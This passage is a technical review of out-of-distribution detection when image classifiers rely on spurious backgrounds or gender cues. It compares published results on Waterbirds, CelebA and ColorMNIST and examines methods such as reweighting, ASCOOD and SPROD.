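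The low rate at $r$ = 0.25 suggests that a familiar setting need not cause many errors by itself. The small gap that remains between spurious and non-spurious inputs may instead arise because the spurious inputs are digits, like the training data, whereas the non-spurious inputs are textures and scenes. A detector could accept a 7 because it looks like a 1, regardless of the background colour.

Zhang and Ranganath removed this difference in their own version of the task. Their training digits are red or green, their shared-nuisance inputs are other digits in the same colours, and their ordinary OOD inputs are other digits in blue. Both kinds of test input therefore contain new digits and differ only in colour.

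They also made the digit match the label in only 75% of the training images. When the colour matches the label in 90%, the best classifier goes by the colour whenever colour and digit disagree. Their ordinary network did much the same, and its accuracy was 48.9%, about chance, on a test set where colour and label were independent. A new red digit gives such a network almost the same evidence as a red training digit. In Ming and colleagues' version, the digit determines the class, so the network could classify by the digit alone, yet detection still got worse as the colour became more informative.

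CelebA provides much less information about the effect of correlation. The spurious result changes by 1.1 points between the two levels, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 4.1 points. Ming and colleagues didn't reduce $r$ below 0.7 because that would have left too few training images, so the experiment has no level at which gender is uninformative. The results for bald men and the non-spurious images differ greatly at both levels. But the non-spurious images contain no faces, unlike the training images and the images of bald men, so this difference could come from any feature that faces share, not just gender.

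### The labels that the scenes receive

If the background causes the errors, the classifier should label an empty scene according to its background. Ming and colleagues found that the Waterbirds classifier labelled 93.9% of water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of land scenes as landbirds, leaving 19.3% of land scenes labelled as waterbirds. A classifier that ignored the background would label about the same share of both as waterbirds, so the difference is strong evidence that the background affects the label.

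The hair-colour classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, the class that men usually belong to in its training data. This is weaker evidence because the test has no bald women for comparison. Some bald men also have grey hair at the sides. Bald men and people with grey hair both tend to be older, so the classifier could be responding to age rather than gender. Age would then be another environmental feature, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

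Neither result measures confidence. A detector can still reject a water scene labeled "waterbird" if the score is low enough, so the labels help explain the errors but don't determine their number.

### Five detectors on the same networks

The classifier's outputs may depend on the background even if its features would let a detector recognise that the bird is missing. Ming and colleagues therefore compared three output-based detectors with two feature-based ones, Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices. ODIN, one of the output-based detectors, slightly changes the input and then applies a softmax with an adjusted temperature. Each cell gives the FPR95 for spurious inputs, then for non-spurious inputs.

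| Detector | ColorMNIST, $r$ = 0.45 | Waterbirds, $r$ = 0.7 | CelebA, $r$ ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 42.99% / 3.15% | 74.68% / 47.53% | 83.70% / 22.60% |
| ODIN | 38.06% / 1.88% | 77.25% / 34.06% | 81.07% / 11.49% |
| Energy | 30.45% / 7.65% | 74.22% / 37.35% | 71.28% / 13.94% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.97% / 0.04% | 69.35% / 0.80% | 78.75% / 2.33% |
| Gram matrices | 4.33% / 0.05% | 58.25% / 0.65% | 81.21% / 3.11% |

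On Waterbirds, replacing the softmax score with Mahalanobis distance cuts the non-spurious FPR95 from 47.53% to 0.80%, but the spurious FPR95 only from 74.68% to 69.35%. The Mahalanobis detector therefore still accepts more than two thirds of the land and water scenes as in-distribution, but a researcher who tested it only on house numbers and the usual scene sets would conclude that the problem was almost solved.

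The feature-based detectors outperform the others on non-spurious inputs in all three tasks. On spurious inputs, their advantage depends on the task. Gram matrices reduce the error greatly on ColorMNIST and moderately on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the energy score has the lowest FPR95. Ming and colleagues write that Mahalanobis distance gives the largest improvement on spurious inputs, but in their results Gram matrices do better on two of the three tasks.

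In a plot of the CelebA features, the training images form two clusters, one for each hair class, with men and women well mixed in both. Bald men fall between the clusters and partly overlap them, while house numbers are clearly separate. A distance-based detector can therefore reject the house numbers easily, but it needs a much more precise boundary to reject the bald men.

### Two later comparisons

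Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison with their own versions of the three tasks. According to the published version of their paper, they trained networks at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They averaged AUROC over five runs. Output-based detection of shared-nuisance inputs got worse as the correlation increased, and was sometimes no better than chance. Feature-based detection changed less but was poor at every correlation. On Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance could do worse than the softmax score even when the correlation was strong, whereas Ming and colleagues had found that it did slightly better.

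The two papers agree closely on the energy score. For ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.98%, and Zhang and Ranganath report 82.14%. The papers therefore disagree mainly about feature-based detectors.

Zhang and Ranganath also trained a separate model to predict the setting from the features. On Waterbirds, this model distinguished water from land with an AUROC of 92.1% at a correlation of 0.7 and 93.5% at 0.9. For gender in CelebA, the figures were 85.2% and 87.5%. The features thus contain nearly as much information about the setting at the weaker correlation as at the stronger one. This helps explain why feature-based detection is about equally poor at both, while output-based detection gets worse as the correlation rises and the final layer gives the setting more weight.

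Regmi mainly studies training with synthetic outliers, but also compared about 30 existing methods on spurious inputs for Waterbirds and CelebA. The table includes two more methods that use features. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector falls outside the main directions of the training features. Relation compares an input with individual training images.

| Detector | Waterbirds FPR95 | Waterbirds AUROC | CelebA FPR95 | CelebA AUROC |
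|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% | 82.5% |
| Energy | 59.2% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 93.6% | 73.8% | 90.9% | 59.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 62.2% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Gram matrices | 92.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| ViM | 39.7% | 85.3% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Relation | 31.7% | 88.4% | 62.2% | 81.8% |

Single-layer Mahalanobis distance accepts more than 90% of the spurious inputs in both tasks, far more than the softmax score. ViM and Relation, which also use features, accept far fewer spurious inputs than the output-based detectors on Waterbirds, but have no such advantage on CelebA. Whether a detector uses features or outputs therefore does not reliably predict how well it will do on spurious inputs.

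In Regmi's comparison, ODIN has an AUROC of 84.9% on Waterbirds, higher than the softmax score's, but an FPR95 of 100%. This can happen if at least 5% of the birds score no higher than the lowest-scoring OOD image. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the birds then also accepts every OOD image, even though most birds score higher than most OOD images.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and Ranganath use features from only the last layer before the output. They attribute part of the disagreement to Ming and colleagues' use of features from all layers, which requires additional OOD data for validation. Regmi reports results for both versions under the same conditions. On Waterbirds, using several layers instead of one lowers FPR95 by 31 points and raises AUROC by 11. On CelebA, it slightly worsens both. The number of layers can therefore explain much of the disagreement about Mahalanobis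 distance on Waterbirds, but not the results on CelebA.

They are also unlikely to explain the difference in results for Gram matrices. Sastry and Oore's method already adds up deviations over the layers, yet it accepts 58% of the spurious Waterbirds inputs in Ming and colleagues' experiment and 93% in Regmi's. The implementation, the training or the data must differ in some other way that affects the result.

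Ming and colleagues classify hair as grey or not grey, while Zhang and Ranganath classify it as blond or not blond. In the grey-hair task, a bald man's gender suggests "grey", but he may have no grey hair, so the two cues can conflict. In the blond task, his gender suggests "not blond", because most people with blond hair are women, and his lack of blond hair suggests the same label. The AUROCs of the two tasks therefore measure different things, even though both tasks are called CelebA and use the same photographs.

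A random seed determines which bird goes on which background when a researcher generates a version of Waterbirds. Zhang and Ranganath's results differed from Ming and colleagues', so they tried other seeds and found that an ordinary network's detection performance changed drastically with the seed. The benefit of their proposed training method persisted across the seeds they tested.

Changing $r$ requires generating a new dataset, so a difference in results between $r$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.9 may reflect chance differences between the datasets as well as the effect of the correlation. Repeating the training on the same images would not reveal the effect of these chance differences. A better experiment would generate several datasets at each value of $r$ and report how much the results vary among them.

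All three papers use a pretrained ResNet-18 for birds and faces, so pretraining alone can't explain why they disagree on those tasks. It may help explain the errors at $r$ = 0.5. A network pretrained on a wide range of photographs may already have features that detect water, and training on balanced backgrounds may not remove them. The ColorMNIST network, which Ming and colleagues trained from scratch, accepted only 5.4% of spurious inputs when the colours were balanced. But the tasks are too different for this comparison to isolate the effect of pretraining. That would require training the Waterbirds classifier both with and without pretraining.

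The papers also continue the training differently. Zhang and Ranganath use a learning rate of 0.00001, while Regmi starts from 0.01. The optimisers differ, so the ratio between these rates means little, but the features may have moved much further from their pretrained state in one experiment than in the other.

The near-perfect scores on non-spurious inputs also depend on the choice of images. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, tests the Waterbirds classifier on five conventional OOD sets that include textures, scenes and photographs of plants and animals. Single-layer Mahalanobis distance accepts 48.4% of these images as in-distribution, compared with 0.80% for Ming and colleagues' detector on house numbers and the two scene sets. Using one layer is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Zhang and Ranganath also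 use one layer and report AUROCs of 98.4% and 99.0% for house numbers, compared with 90.7% for Regmi's conventional sets.

Some of Regmi's conventional images presumably show forests or lakes. These would be wrongly labeled as conventional, because conventional OOD inputs must have an environment that is absent from the training data. Such mislabeling could partly explain why the gap between spurious and conventional inputs for the softmax score is 9.5 points in Regmi's experiment, compared with 27 points in Ming and colleagues' experiment at $r$ = 0.7.

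### What the Waterbirds test images measure

The test mostly measures whether a detector responds to the bird's absence, although some of the land and water scenes may contain a boat or a person. It provides little evidence about whether the detector would respond to a new object in the bird's place.

If a missing bird is the harder case, the 74% error at $r$ = 0.7 overstates the problem for boats. But a new object could be harder to detect if its shape resembles a bird's. The results for empty scenes don't determine which effect is larger.

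The pasted backgrounds in the training images create a second difficulty, because they can leave sharp edges around the bird and mismatched lighting and resolution. An untouched scene has none of these traces, so a detector could reject it because it lacks a pasted edge rather than because it lacks a bird. This would make detection look better than it is, and the advantage would disappear when the classifier was given an ordinary photograph of a bird.

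Regmi's results on other datasets give some reason to suspect that image statistics matter. He also trains classifiers to distinguish models of aircraft and cars, and uses photographs of held-out models from the same two datasets as OOD inputs. These ID and OOD photographs should have similar image statistics and differ mainly in the object.

| OOD inputs | AUROC, Mahalanobis with several layers | AUROC, Mahalanobis with one layer |
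|---|---|---|
| Held-out aircraft | 49.7% | 66.5% |
| Held-out cars | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| Spurious inputs for CelebA | 56.4% | 59.4% |
| Spurious inputs for Waterbirds | 84.7% | 73.8% |

The version with several layers is at chance on aircraft and cars and only slightly better on faces. The additional layers help on only one dataset in the table, Waterbirds. Early layers of an image network mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, so one would expect this pattern if the additional layers detected differences in image statistics rather than the absence of a bird. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the absence of a bird itself changes the edges and textures in a picture of a lake, while two similar aircraft may differ only in details that early layers don't represent.

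The gap between spurious and non-spurious inputs has the same weakness, because the house-number images differ from the land and water scenes in source, object scale and colour range. An experiment that isolated the environment would keep the new object fixed and change only the background, as Zhang and Ranganath do with their blue digits.

A researcher could do the same for birds with the existing procedure by cutting out boats and cats, pasting each onto both the training backgrounds and indoor scenes, and comparing the acceptance rates. Every test image would contain a pasted object, so a detector could no longer use the edges to tell which images are OOD. To test the effect of a missing bird separately, the researcher could paste a bird-shaped patch of water into a water scene, which would leave an edge but no bird.

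## Experiments that change the training or the score

If a detector accepts a photograph of an empty lake because its classifier learned to rely on water, training the classifier to ignore water should make detection easier. Zhang and Ranganath test this idea with two changes to training, one for output-based detectors and one for feature-based detectors. Both changes require knowing the background of every training photograph.

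### Reweighting the four groups

To make the outputs less dependent on the background, Zhang and Ranganath multiply each photograph's contribution to the training loss by

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ the background. The weight is large when the label is rare for that background. In the invented example below, a training set has 200 waterbirds and 800 landbirds, and $r$ = 0.9.

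| Group | Photographs | $p(y)$ | $p(y \mid z)$ | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 180 | 0.2 | 180/260 = 0.69 | 0.29 | 52 |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 0.2 | 20/740 = 0.027 | 7.4 | 148 |
| Landbird on water | 80 | 0.8 | 80/260 = 0.31 | 2.6 | 208 |
| Landbird on land | 720 | 0.8 | 720/740 = 0.97 | 0.82 | 592 |

Before weighting, 69% of the water photographs show a waterbird, compared with 3% of the land photographs. After weighting, the figure is 20% for both, so the background no longer helps predict the label. Zhang and Ranganath also apply the weights to the validation loss, which they use to choose the final version of the network. With an unweighted validation loss, they could end up choosing a version that relies on the water background.

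Puli and colleagues proved that if the background can be identified from the image, the ideal classifier for the reweighted data does at least as well as guessing from the class frequencies, no matter how the link between bird and background changes. A classifier that relies on water can do much worse than guessing when the link reverses. The proof covers only classification, so Zhang and Ranganath have to test by experiment their argument that a classifier with this guarantee is also more likely to detect spurious inputs.

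Their main comparison uses Waterbirds at $r$ = 0.7 and the energy score. The table gives the AUROC for spurious inputs, with standard errors over four runs. The first six rows come from Ming and colleagues, who had tried five methods designed to generalise across environments.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (Ming and colleagues) | 80.98 ± 2.22% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 81.29 ± 2.62% |
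| Risk extrapolation | 81.25 ± 2.49% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 82.94 ± 2.29% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 81.11 ± 3.10% |
| Conditional domain-adversarial training | 82.13 ± 1.76% |
| Ordinary (Zhang and Ranganath) | 82.14 ± 1.55% |
| Reweighted (Zhang and Ranganath) | 86.86 ± 1.59% |

Reweighting raises AUROC by 4.7 points. Zhang and Ranganath call this statistically significant, but the gain is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference, which is borderline with four runs per method. The gain also persisted when they regenerated the dataset with other seeds, which is probably better evidence.

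The reason for the improvement is less certain. On Waterbirds, the weights also balance the two classes, so part of the gain could come from that balance. In the example above, balancing the classes would multiply every waterbird's weight by a further 2.5 and every landbird's by 0.625. The classification results do not rule this out. If reweighting had made the network much less reliant on the background, accuracy should have risen on a test set where bird and background are unrelated. At $r$ = 0.7, accuracy was 93.1% with ordinary training and 92.9% with reweighting. At $r$ = 0.9, it rose from 89.4% to 90.9% with reweighting, and the gains at that correlation were larger for hair colour (84.7% to 89.0%) and coloured digits (48.9% to 75.9%).

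Reweighting imitates a dataset in which the background is uninformative, so Ming and colleagues' results at $r$ = 0.5 give a rough idea of the most it could achieve. Their ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 88.5% at that level, not far above the reweighted classifier's 86.9%. Breaking the correlation seems to undo much of the damage it caused, but the detector still accepted about 60% of the land and water scenes at $r$ = 0.5.

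Undersampling, which discards photographs from the common groups until the groups are balanced, gave about the same output-based detection as reweighting on Waterbirds at $r$ = 0.9, but classification was less accurate and feature-based detection was worse. The one exception to the benefit of reweighting was the energy score on the coloured digits, which did not improve although the other output-based scores did.

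### Why the invariant-learning methods did not help

The five methods in the table failed even though they also used information about the background. Zhang and Ranganath attribute this mainly to the choice of environments. Ming and colleagues used the backgrounds themselves as environments, with all the water photographs in one and all the land photographs in the other.

Risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss between environments. Like invariant risk minimisation, it needs environments in which the same background appears with different labels. If one environment contains only water and the other only land, a network can learn a separate rule for each, and doing well in the first doesn't restrict what it does in the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues' shortcut shows that even suitable environments may be too few.

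Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst loss over mixtures of predefined groups. If the groups are "water" and "land", a mixture can contain more or fewer water photographs, but it can't change the share of waterbirds within each group. In the example above, that share stays at 69% for water and 3% for land, so the background remains just as informative about the bird. Defining four groups by bird and background would fix this. However, the method would still respond only to the group with the worst loss and could stop improving the others, although a detector needs high scores for all ID inputs.

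Domain-adversarial training trains the network to produce features that don't predict the environment. In the original data, the bird predicts the background, so the network can meet this requirement by discarding information about the bird. The conditional version avoids this problem by applying the requirement within each class. But Puli and colleagues' results imply that, for some families of distributions, the conditional version is never better than the reweighted classifier and is sometimes strictly worse.

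None of the gains over Ming and colleagues' ordinary classifier exceeds its standard error, so the experiment provides little evidence about which explanation matters most and doesn't show that these methods must fail. A fairer test of group distributionally robust optimisation would use all four groups, as Sagawa and colleagues did for classification.

### Removing the background from the features

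Reweighting leaves nearly all the background information in the features. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model to predict the background, or the person's gender in CelebA, from the features, and the table gives its AUROC.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighted | Reweighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, correlation 0.7 | 92.1% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Waterbirds, correlation 0.9 | 93.5% | 92.7% | 74.5% |
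| CelebA, correlation 0.7 | 85.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% |
| CelebA, correlation 0.9 | 87.5% | 85.2% | 72.1% |

The reweighted network still encodes the water, and presumably its final layer just gives the water less weight. That may be enough for an output-based detector, but a Mahalanobis distance is computed before the final layer. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty for feature-based detection:

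$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda\, I_{\perp}(z;\, r(x), y).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ is the reweighted classification loss, $r(x)$ the features, and $I_{\perp}$ the mutual information under the reweighted distribution. To estimate the penalty, they train a second network, the critic, to predict the background from the features and the label. The penalty grows as the critic's predictions improve, so the classifier learns features that make this prediction harder. They retrain the critic for two epochs after every classifier update, which takes a lot of computation, but the detector runs at its usual speed after training.

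The penalty only makes sense after reweighting. In the example's original data, 90% of waterbirds but only 10% of landbirds are on water. Any feature that identifies the bird therefore also contains information about the background, and penalizing that information would push the network to discard features that identify the bird. After reweighting, 26% of each kind are on water, so a feature can identify the bird without containing information about the background.

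The critic also needs to receive the label. Suppose that a semantic feature $y$ and a nuisance $z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the network adds them, subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The result alone gives no information about $z$, because $y$ could be anything, but with $y$ as well, $z$ can be recovered exactly. Now suppose that a new class has $y$ between −1 and 0. Half of its inputs have a sum between 0 and 1, the same range as the training data, so no detector based on this feature can completely separate the new class from the training data. The feature $r(x) = y$ would separate them perfectly. A critic that receives $y$ would penalise the sum and allow $y$. In the Waterbirds experiment at $r$ = 0.9, the penalty also worked better with the label than without it.

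Together, reweighting and the penalty generally improved Mahalanobis detection of spurious inputs. At a correlation of 0.9 on CelebA, the results varied too much between runs to show a clear benefit. The coloured digits were an exception, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to the dataset's design. Because the digit matches the label in only 75% of the images, both classes contain zeros and ones. Features that describe only the digit then form two clusters in each class. Mahalanobis distance fits one Gaussian per class, with its mean in the empty space between the clusters, so the training images look unusual. At a correlation of 0.7, AUROC for new digits in a new colour fell from 99.5% to 65.0%.

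The penalty can also harm output-based detection. For detecting house numbers with the Waterbirds classifier at $r$ = 0.9, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 91.5% with ordinary training, 96.3% with reweighting and 69.8% with reweighting and the penalty. For Mahalanobis distance, the corresponding figures were 99.0%, 98.5% and 100%. A researcher therefore has to choose the detector before training the network. The penalty also reduced classification accuracy on Waterbirds at $r$ = 0.7, from 92.9% with reweighting alone to 88.8%.

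### Using the border of the image

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the Waterbirds experiment using the outer border of each image instead of the background label. A separate classifier predicts the type of bird from the border alone, and its estimate replaces $p(y \mid z)$ in the weight. If the border shows water and this classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.31, a photograph of a landbird gets a weight of 0.8/0.31, or 2.6, as before. Detection and classification were about as good as with the exact background labels.

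This substitute works because the birds are near the centre of the pictures and the background extends to the edges. The researcher no longer has to label each photograph, but has to know where the background is. The classifier's probabilities also need to be accurate. If the classifier wrongly gave a landbird on water a probability of 0.01, that photograph's weight would be 80. Where a bird's tail or wing reaches the border, reweighting would treat part of the bird as background.

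Zhang and Ranganath suggest other image transformations for other nuisances. Shuffling the pixels destroys shapes but preserves brightness and colour, so the shuffled image could represent differences between cameras or lighting. There is no obvious transformation of this kind for gender in CelebA.

### Outliers made from the training photographs

A researcher could train the network with examples of backgrounds without birds instead of labelling the background of each photograph. Regmi's method, ASCOOD, generates such examples from the training images and labels alone. It damages the object in copies of the training photographs, leaves the surroundings, and trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on these copies.

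For a photograph $x$ with true class $c$, ASCOOD computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every pixel value:

$$G = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A large entry means that a small change to the pixel would strongly affect the logit. Regmi assumes that these entries lie mostly on the object. ASCOOD keeps a chosen percentage of the largest entries, sets the others to zero, and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

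$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}.$$

A large $\alpha$ damages the bird beyond recognition but leaves most of the scenery intact. Adding the gradient also raises the logit of the true class, at least roughly, so the network tends to be confident about an image that no longer shows a proper bird. Subtracting the gradient would also damage the bird, but it would lower the logit, giving the network an easier example. ASCOOD generates the outliers from the network during training, so the first ones may be poor because the network hasn't yet learned which pixels matter.

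The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, U).$$

The first is the usual classification loss on the original photograph. The second measures how far the probabilities $p'$ for the damaged photograph are from the uniform distribution $U$. With two classes, the second is smallest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5.

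ASCOOD also standardises the features before the final layer. It subtracts the mean of each image's feature values, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant $\sigma$. With $m$ features, the resulting vector always has length $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, so the network can't become more confident by producing longer feature vectors. Regmi adds this step because overconfidence upsets the balance between the two losses. He gives their gradients with respect to the logit of class $k$ as $p_k - y_k$ for the original image, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and $p'_k - 1/C$ for the outlier, where $C$ is the number of classes. If a two-class network gives both images a probability of 0.99 for the true class, the gradients have sizes 0.01 and 0.49, so the outlier has the larger effect. When both probabilities are below 0.75, the original image does.

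The second gradient in this argument is wrong because it belongs to the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p')$. For the loss as printed, the gradient at a probability of 0.99 is about 0.045 instead of 0.49. The outlier still has the larger effect, but by much less than the argument implies. The experiments are therefore the best evidence of whether standardisation helps.

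The table gives results for spurious inputs. Outlier exposure takes its outliers from an external collection of images, and MixOE blends such images with the training data. On Waterbirds, the external images were photographs of cars. CIDER is a contrastive training method that uses no external images.

| Training | Waterbirds FPR95 | Waterbirds AUROC | CelebA FPR95 | CelebA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
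| Ordinary, softmax score | 60.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% | 82.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3% | 92.6% | 100.0% | 70.2% |
| MixOE | 42.1% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| CIDER | 49.3% | 84.6% | 50.4% | 85.4% |
| ASCOOD | 11.4% | 97.5% | 42.6% | 86.5% |

On Waterbirds, ASCOOD accepts about a fifth as many spurious inputs as the ordinary classifier with a softmax score. The land and water scenes in the test set contain none of the artificial noise found in the outliers, so the network must have learned something more general than to be uncertain about that noise. Classification accuracy is only slightly lower, at 93.6% instead of 93.7% on Waterbirds and 96.6% instead of 96.7% on CelebA.

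Regmi attributes part of ASCOOD's success to the scenery that its outliers share with the training photographs. The results for outlier exposure only partly support this explanation. Using photographs of cars as outliers greatly improved detection on Waterbirds, although they were not chosen to resemble its lakes and forests, so an outlier can be useful without the training background. But on CelebA, outlier exposure did much worse than ordinary training, while ASCOOD reduced errors on both datasets. ASCOOD's advantage on CelebA is modest, and it still accepts more than four in ten photographs of bald men as in-distribution.

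To find out which parts of the method matter, Regmi mainly used classifiers of cars and aircraft, with held-out models as the OOD inputs.

| Version | Cars FPR95 | Cars AUROC | Aircraft FPR95 | Aircraft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.8% | 91.9% | 47.9% | 89.8% |
| Subtract the gradient | 60.2% | 86.3% | 50.2% | 83.6% |
| Shuffle the important pixels | 63.8% | 85.4% | 48.0% | 83.9% |
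| Add the gradient, raw features | 54.9% | 90.2% | 55.2% | 88.7% |
| Add the gradient, features scaled to length 1 | 51.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% | 85.7% |

Adding the gradient and standardising the features both help. For aircraft, however, shuffling the important pixels gives the same FPR95 as adding the gradient, and only the AUROC is lower. These tests also use new objects that closely resemble the training objects, so they don't measure how much each component contributes when an input is hard to detect because of a familiar background, such as a lake.

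The idea of damaging only the important pixels can also be applied to the score. ODIN slightly changes every pixel, whereas Regmi's version changes only the most important ones. Regmi's version reduced FPR95 from 77.0% to 61.3% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but gave no such improvement on Waterbirds or CelebA.

The assumption about gradients is least likely to hold for classifiers that rely heavily on spurious features. If a classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, the largest gradients may fall on the water. ASCOOD would then damage the water, leave the bird intact, and train the network to be uncertain about an image that still shows a waterbird. Regmi's examples from Waterbirds show damage to the birds late in training, so this evidently didn't happen throughout that dataset. It could still happen with a stronger correlation or a bird that is harder to recognise.

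*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, reviews several other methods that alter the photographs more directly. KIRBY finds the regions that most affect the classification, fills them with background-like content, and trains a small network to reject the results. BackMix keeps the object and its label but replaces patches of the background with patches from other images. KIRBY's outliers should resemble empty lakes more closely than ASCOOD's damaged birds do, but both methods have to locate the object using a classifier that may rely on the background.

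### Several prototypes for each class

Zohrabi and colleagues change the score and leave the network as it is. Their method, SPROD, uses a network pretrained on other images and needs only the class labels of the training photographs. It doesn't need background labels or OOD examples, and it has no settings to tune.

The method has three stages:

1. It scales each photograph's features to length 1 and averages them within each class. These averages are the initial prototypes. Each training photograph then gets the label of its nearest prototype.
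2. It splits each class into the photographs that received the correct label and those that received a wrong one, with a separate group for each wrong label. The average of each group becomes a new prototype.
3. It reassigns every photograph to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages. This moves rare photographs that stage 1 happened to label correctly out of the majority group.

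The score of a test image is its negative distance to the nearest prototype of any class. The method assumes that misclassified photographs share spurious features with the class they are mistaken for. For example, if stage 1 labels a waterbird as a landbird, the reason should be that the bird is on land.

A simplified example with two features, and without the scaling to length 1, shows what this can achieve. Shape is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for an empty scene, and background is 1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. With $r$ = 0.9, the waterbird average is (1, 1.2) and the landbird average is (−1, −1.2).

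| Photograph | Distance to nearest prototype, stage 1 | Distance to nearest prototype, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.30 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.02 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.04 | 1 |

In stage 1, the empty lake is closer to a prototype than the waterbird on land. The rare birds are 10% of the data, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept some of them, and therefore also the lake, which is closer. In stage 3, the rare birds have their own prototypes and the detector can reject the lake. The improvement comes from recognising the rare birds as ID, since the lake's distance has hardly changed.

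The assumption can fail in the same example. If the background values are 1 and −1 instead, the waterbird on land is 1.8 from the waterbird average and 2.01 from the landbird average, so stage 1 labels it correctly. Stage 2 then finds no minority group, and the biased prototypes remain. A weaker background can therefore distort the prototypes without causing the mistakes that SPROD uses to find the rare birds. Real features vary within each group, however, so stage 1 will usually mislabel some rare birds, and stage 3 can then collect others.

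Mistakes can have other causes, such as incorrect labels or similar species. If someone had labelled a few landbirds as waterbirds, stage 2 could give "waterbird" a prototype made of landbirds.

### Where SPROD improves detection

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five tasks, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and the strongest correlation available for each dataset. The closest competitor on average was KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training photographs. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

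| Training data | Spurious OOD inputs | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Scenes without birds | 98.6% / 4.8% | 98.8% / 4.7% |
| CelebA | Bald men | 54.5% / 94.4% | 61.6% / 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | Street or country scenes with another object but no car | 91.1% / 42.5% | 97.4% / 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | Held-out animals on similar backgrounds | 79.7% / 79.9% | 82.1% / 70.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Spurious features alone, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird | 77.4% / 70.4% | 85.3% / 58.0% |
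| Average | | 80.3% / 58.4% | 85.0% / 49.1% |

SPROD's average gains are 4.7 points in AUROC and 9.3 points in FPR95. About half the gain in FPR95 comes from UrbanCars, where both the scenery and a second object are linked to the type of car. On Waterbirds, SPROD has almost no advantage because KNN already detects nearly all the empty scenes. On CelebA, both methods accept more than 93% of the bald men, which is arguably correct because the classes are "blond" and "not blond".

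SPROD has the highest AUROC on all five tasks, but three other scores have a lower FPR95 on the ImageNet classes. Zohrabi and colleagues note that this dataset fits their assumption poorly. Most of its spurious features, such as the bird feeder that makes the network predict "hummingbird", belong to only one class. These features therefore don't create a group of hummingbirds that the network mistakes for another class.

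The SPROD paper tested whether any extra prototypes would have worked as well by replacing the split by misclassification with ordinary clustering, using the same number of prototypes. SPROD was generally better on the datasets with strong correlations, though only slightly better at separating the spurious inputs, and the methods performed similarly on the other datasets. A simple average per class also did well on Waterbirds at $r$ = 0.5, but the full three-stage method was clearly more robust at $r$ = 0.9.

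With the same prototypes, applying a softmax to the negative distances made detection substantially worse, especially with two classes. The softmax discards how far the image is from all the classes.

### Training on the dataset can make detection worse

Zohrabi and colleagues also compared networks with and without fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning generally made detection worse, particularly for feature-based scores, with both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. Increasing the correlation hurt output-based scores more than feature-based ones.

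This result complicates Zhang and Ranganath's explanation of feature-based errors. A pretrained network presumably encodes water and forests too, yet distances in its features detect almost every empty scene, so background information can't be enough to cause the failure by itself. The features that fail may also lack information about the object. A network trained on thousands of photographs of different things has to encode much more about a bird than one trained only to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and fine-tuning may discard some of that information. Zhang and Ranganath's argument allows for this, since they say background information causes errors when few dimensions describe the object.

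Pretraining, like the background labels, is then a source of extra information. It works well for birds because ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, but a pretrained network may not encode the relevant object in a factory or a medical scan. Pretraining also isn't sufficient with every score. On the unchanged ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 62.3% on Waterbirds.

Models trained on captioned images can also use the names of the classes. Maximum Concept Matching compares an image with a short text for each class and needs no training photographs. Zohrabi and colleagues list its published AUROC on Waterbirds as 98.4%, but two later papers that used it as a baseline report 93.3% and 90.3%. Scores for the same method can therefore differ by eight points between papers that name the same dataset. SPROD's 98.8%, ASCOOD's 97.5% and the 86.9% from reweighting also come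 from different networks and different versions of Waterbirds, so they don't give a reliable ranking.

### When every waterbird is on water

The methods differ most in what they need to know, and each can fail when that information is missing or misleading.

| Method | Extra information | Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
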